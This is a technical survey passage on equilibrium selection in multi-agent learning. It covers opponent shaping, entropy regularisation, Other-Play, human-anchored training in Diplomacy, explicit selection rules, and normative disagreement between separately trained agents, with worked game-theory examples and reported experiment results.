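### Enlarging the basin of a chosen equilibrium

In the original Stag Hunt, each hunter gains when the other becomes more likely to choose stag. The first hunter can encourage this by raising its own probability $p$, because the second hunter's next learning step then favours stag more. The first hunter's payoff rises by $4p$ per unit of $q$, and the second hunter's step rises by $4\alpha$ per unit of $p$, so the shaping term is the product, $16\alpha p$. At $\alpha = 1/16$, adding this term to gradient ascent for both hunters gives

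$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 4q - 3 + p, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 4p - 3 + q.$$

Hare is still an equilibrium, but the boundary of its basin moves from $p + q = 1.5$ to $p + q = 1.2$, which raises the share of uniformly random starts that reach stag from 12.5% to 32%.

Shcherbinin and colleagues use a more general method, Meta-MAPG, which looks ahead over several learning steps. They first pick a criterion, such as payoff dominance, that marks some equilibria as targets. They then ask how often a run enters the region from which ordinary gradient learning would settle at a target. The update is

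$$F = v + \lambda\,(M^{\text{own}} + M^{\text{peer}}),$$

where $v$ is the ordinary gradient and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. The own-learning term accounts for how an agent's current policy affects its own later learning, and the peer-learning term for how it affects the other agents' learning. At an equilibrium where the ordinary gradients are zero, the own-learning term is zero too, but the peer-learning term generally isn't. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore expected the peer term to do the selecting, and tested each term separately over 100 paired seeds:

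| Update | Stag Hunt: runs reaching stag | Iterated prisoner's dilemma: runs reaching cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| With both terms | 42% | 37% |

The difference between 32% and 37% is well within the margin of error, so the peer term accounts for essentially all of the effect. On a grid of 441 starting points in Stag Hunt, the full correction moved 72 from hare to stag and none from stag to hare. Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 increased the share reaching stag from 29.8% to 62.8%.

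Their theorem requires the correction to be aligned with the target. If $J$ is the matrix of the correction's derivatives at the target equilibrium, the condition is

$$\mu_M = -\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac{J + J^\top}{2}\right) > 0,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. When it holds, the correction strengthens the pull towards a point near the target, and the region where the theorem guarantees convergence grows. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the worked example above, $\mu_M$ is −1, yet stag's basin more than doubles.

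Shcherbinin and colleagues did not measure $\mu_M$. The average cosine of 0.83 between the correction and the direction of mutual cooperation supports the idea behind the theorem but doesn't test the theorem itself. The theorem also assumes a finite parameter, but their Stag Hunt policies use log-odds, so always choosing stag corresponds to an infinite one.

The correction can't stay on forever if the aim is an equilibrium of the original game. The peer term doesn't vanish there, so it shifts the resting point by an amount roughly proportional to $\lambda$, much as LOLA moves the tandem riders away from $s = 1$. To avoid this, one can shape first and then cool, by switching the correction off or reducing it fast enough. If the run is already in the target's basin and stays there, ordinary gradient learning then takes it to the equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, this schedule reached stag in 42.5%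 of 80 runs, compared with 41.25% when the correction stayed on and 31.25% without it. Over 2,000 steps, cooling therefore made no measurable difference compared with leaving the correction on.

The results with neural networks are much weaker. In an Overcooked kitchen where a counter separates the cooks and neither can make soup alone, all five training methods had a median return of zero across 25 seeds each. The peer-only version had the highest average, 4.77, but 4.68 of that came from a single seed that scored 117. Ordinary learning averaged 3.10, with four successful seeds. The shape-then-cool version had no successful seeds, which shows how important it is to reach the right basin before the correction ends. In a neural version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, every run ended in mutual defection.

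Whether shaping helps also depends on the game. In Chicken, each driver gains if the other learns to swerve, and can teach the other to swerve by going straight more often. So with small steps, the shaping term pushes both drivers towards going straight.

### Changing the objective so that one solution remains

The entropy of a policy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, measures how random it is. Entropy regularisation adds $\tau H(\pi_i)$ to each player's payoff, which rewards randomness. The best reply then gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$, where $Q(a)$ is the action's average payoff. If every player replies to the others in this way, their policies form a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995.

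Take the two oncoming drivers who get 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. Let $x$ and $y$ be each driver's probability of keeping right minus its probability of keeping left. The conditions for a quantal response equilibrium are

$$x = \tanh\frac{y}{2\tau}, \qquad y = \tanh\frac{x}{2\tau}.$$

At $\tau = 0.25$ there are three solutions. In two of them both drivers favour the same side, each choosing it with probability 0.979, and in the third they choose at random. When $\tau$ is at least 1/2, the random solution is the only one. This is because $\tanh z$ is closer to zero than $z$ is for any nonzero $z$, so in any other solution $x$ and $y$ would each have to be smaller in size than the other, which is impossible.

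Every run now agrees, but the drivers choose the same side only half the time. A penalty that leaves only one equilibrium doesn't necessarily leave a good one. In Stag Hunt, the earlier Q-learning calculation showed that the remaining solution is the one near hare.

*DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to teams of language-model agents. One agent might expect the team to divide a problem into parts, while another expects everyone to propose a full answer and then debate. Either method could work if all the agents used it. The temperature $\tau$ can differ between agents and situations. The equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a constant $L_c$, which measures how strongly changes in the agents' policies can reinforce each other.

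For the oncoming drivers, whose interests coincide completely, $L_c$ is exactly 1/2, the threshold found above. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, it is 0. These two simplest examples don't fit Xie and colleagues' description of $L_c = 0$ as the fully cooperative case. $L_c$ depends on whether the players can reinforce each other's choices, as they can when they share a convention.

One version of DICE leaves the language models unchanged and learns how to adjust their prompts. Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, it beat comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points. The other version fine-tunes a small part of each model, and its average gain on the same benchmarks was 8.5 points. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the uniqueness condition can be too strict for language models and treat it mainly as a guide to design. The benchmark gains show that the methods are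 useful, but not that the trained teams had only one equilibrium.

### Removing arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play for cooperative games in which separate parties train agents that must later work together. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating and are rewarded only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

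In self-play, a pair can settle on any of the nine better levers and earn 1. But those levers differ only in their labels, so players from different runs match only one time in nine and average 0.11. The tenth lever is different from the others, and players from different runs who both choose it earn 0.9.

Other-Play builds this reasoning into the objective. During training, an agent's partner uses the same policy after a random relabelling $\phi$ that leaves the game unchanged:

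$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\phi\bigl[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\bigr],$$

where $J$ is the shared payoff. Choosing one of the nine better levers now scores only 0.11 in training as well, so the agents learn to choose the tenth.

In Hanabi, the relabellings are permutations of the five colours. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of SAD agents from 2.5 to 15.3, and that of SAD agents that also learned to predict which cards were playable from 17.7 to 22.1. Self-play scores stayed at about 24 in every case.

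Twenty people then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons and tied in two. But the self-play agent came from an earlier project with less computing power, so Other-Play may not account for the whole difference.

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it removes only the choices that those symmetries make arbitrary. One Hanabi agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping the colours changes neither this rule nor one in which every colour hint means "discard your first card", so two runs could still learn different rules. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) analyses a two-stage lever game with the same problem and proposes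 adding a tie-breaking rule that all parties share.

High entropy regularisation can remove symmetric conventions without needing a list of the game's symmetries. Forkel and colleagues show this in the three-action game from earlier, where matching on either of the first two actions scores 2, mismatching them scores −2, and the third action always scores 1.

Suppose each player chooses each of the first two actions with probability $x$. Those actions are then worth $1 - 2x$ on average and the third is worth 1, so a quantal response equilibrium requires

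$$1 - 2x = x\,e^{2x/\tau}.$$

If one player then favours the first action over the second by a small amount $d$, the first becomes worth $4d$ more than the second to the other player. That player's best reply favours the first action by $4xd/\tau$. The imbalance dies out if $\tau$ is greater than $4x$, and substituting $x = \tau/4$ into the equation gives a threshold of $\tau \approx 1.10$. In Forkel and colleagues' experiments, runs stopped forming different conventions somewhere between $\tau = 1.0$ and $\tau = 1.2$.

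At the threshold, the players choose the third action only 45% of the time, but it is their most likely action. If they always take their most likely action after training, they earn 1 with any partner from any run, whereas random pairings of the two symmetric conventions average 0.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every cooperative game of this type has such a threshold. Above it, learning with exact gradients and tables of action preferences reaches the same symmetric policy from any starting point. An earlier version of the theorem also covered noisy updates of finite size, but they withdrew that part after finding a mistake in the proof.

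The theorem doesn't cover neural networks either, but in Hanabi, raising the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 3.57 to 24.28 with three players, and from 0.31 to 24.10 with four. Each setting used four seeds. Ordinary self-play can therefore produce compatible agents in this game if training keeps them random enough.

The method fails when a good symmetric plan requires near-certainty. In one small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10, while giving up earns 1. Alice can send a free "on" or "off" signal, whose meaning is arbitrary, or reveal the animal at a cost. When revealing costs 3, high entropy leads Alice to reveal, and the pair earn 7. When it costs 8, revealing would still earn 2, but Bob is too random during training for Alice to rely on a correct guess, so she learns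 to give up and earn 1. In the card game Yokai, runs agreed only when entropy was so high that they barely learned to play.

### Anchoring agents to human play

Human behaviour can supply a convention that symmetry alone can't. If $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates people, a penalty for departing from it changes player $i$'s objective to

$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i).$$

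If the imitation policy gives every action the same probability, this is entropy regularisation with temperature $\lambda$. A different imitation policy selects a different solution. Suppose human drivers keep right 90% of the time and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The oncoming drivers' game again has only one solution, but both drivers now keep right 98.4% of the time instead of half the time. If $\lambda$ is only 0.1, a solution in which both drivers keep left becomes possible again.

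*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of penalty to train an agent called Diplodocus. Like DORA, Diplodocus approximates an equilibrium on each turn, but its search includes the penalty, and the human anchor stays fixed throughout training. The search draws $\lambda$ from a range of values to represent players who follow human habits more or less closely. Diplodocus plays with a low $\lambda$, which gives it more freedom to choose strong moves while still modeling the other players as fairly human.

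In games among a mixed population of AI agents, where the average score was 14.3%, two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28%, and DORA scored 13%. An agent that began from human play but trained without the penalty scored 15%. It drifted away from human play, as in the earlier experiments, and predicted human moves less accurately as training continued.

The researchers also organised 200 games involving 62 people, with one AI agent and six humans in each game. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged scores of 27% and 26% over 50 games each, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. An agent trained to exploit the human imitation policy averaged 23%. The standard errors are about four percentage points, so the tournament doesn't clearly separate that agent from Diplodocus, although the games among AI agents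 do.

Meta's Cicero, published later in 2022, extended human-anchored planning to the version of Diplomacy where players negotiate in writing. It ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league.

Anchoring needs data from the people the agents will meet, and it can preserve a poor convention as easily as a good one. If the people in the data nearly always hunt hare, a strong anchor will keep the agents hunting hare even though hunting stag together has a higher payoff. Anchoring also doesn't show whether separate runs agree, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't report cross-play results between seeds of Diplodocus.

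### Selecting by an explicit rule

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method for games in which every player ranks the same outcome first. Each agent learns as if the others will choose what is best for it, which is reasonable when they all share a best outcome. The method reached the best equilibrium in a range of small games and earned higher returns than seven other algorithms in larger ones. Players share a best outcome in Stag Hunt but not in Chicken, where two drivers who each expected the other to swerve would both go straight.

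Nash-Q learning lets a designer specify the rule for choosing an equilibrium. At each state, it estimates every player's payoff for each combination of actions, calculates the equilibria of the resulting one-shot game, and applies the rule to pick one. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, choose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff and break ties by the highest minimum payoff to any player. In Stag Hunt, this rule selects stag because its total payoff is 8, compared with 6 for hare.

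In Chicken, the two pure equilibria tie on both counts, so a tiny error in the estimated payoffs could switch the selector from one to the other. Adalat and colleagues' convergence theorem rules out such cases by assuming that small changes in the estimates change the selected payoffs only slightly. Computing equilibria at every state is also slow. Nash-Q finished in only one of eight test environments, Stag Hunt, and exceeded the 96-hour limit in the other seven.

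### Disagreement over the criterion

All these methods can make runs agree on an undesirable outcome. Shcherbinin and colleagues leave the choice of criterion open and note that payoff, welfare, fairness and robustness can conflict. Payoff and robustness already conflict among these methods, since the most robust choice yields a lower payoff than the best convention.

Fairness is harder because the parties may disagree about what it requires. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones:

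| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. A third standard, maximizing the product of the two players' average payoffs, selects a shared coin toss between the concerts, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5. Risk dominance doesn't favor either pure equilibrium, because the product of the deviation losses is 4 at both.

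The total also depends on the units. If we triple the column player's payoffs, that player's preferences stay the same, but Stravinsky now has the higher total, 8 instead of 7.

Suppose two companies train negotiating agents separately, one to maximise the total payoff and the other to protect the worse-off player. Each agent does well when paired with copies of itself, but when the two meet, one chooses Bach and the other Stravinsky, and both get 0. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

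They compared two pairs of games. The first pair was repeated versions of this game and a related one in which agents collect coins on a grid. The second was two social dilemmas that have a single obvious way to cooperate. Agents from different runs usually cooperated in the social dilemmas. In the first pair, cross-play scores fell slightly when agents had the same standard of fairness and sharply when they had different ones.

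LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness, but its runs reached different efficient outcomes in the concert game, so agents from different runs failed in cross-play. Shaping can therefore steer agents away from bad equilibria without ensuring that separate runs learn the same good one.

The parties could agree on a criterion before training, which is easiest in symmetric games. If the payoffs at the two concerts were (3, 2) and (2, 3), a fair coin toss would satisfy every standard that treats the players alike, provided both agents could see the result. Impartial standards can also rule out some equilibria in asymmetric games. For example, if one equilibrium has payoffs of (15, 10) and another has payoffs of (1, 11), the second is not the better choice under any of the usual standards.

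If several reasonable criteria remain, the parties can agree on a set of acceptable ones instead of choosing one. Stastny and colleagues tested agents that start with one criterion from their set and draw again from that set when they detect that the other agent is following a different criterion in it. These agents punish only behaviour that fits no criterion in their set. In the concert game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no criterion in common.

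Flexibility has a cost, however. An agent that accepts both concerts will end up at Stravinsky with a partner that accepts only Stravinsky. If two flexible agents reach each concert half the time, and we ignore the rounds they lose while searching, the companies' choice of what to accept is itself a game:

| | Column company accepts both | Column company accepts only Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row company accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
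| **Row company accepts only Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game has the same structure as Chicken, where insisting on one concert corresponds to going straight. Allowing agents to be flexible therefore moves the problem of selecting an equilibrium from training to the companies' decisions about how to train.

A contract or an industry standard could settle the choice of equilibrium before deployment, but the parties would need to know each other's payoffs, and each may have a reason to misreport its own. Stastny and colleagues assume in their experiments that the agents know both sides' payoffs exactly. For future work, they suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use.
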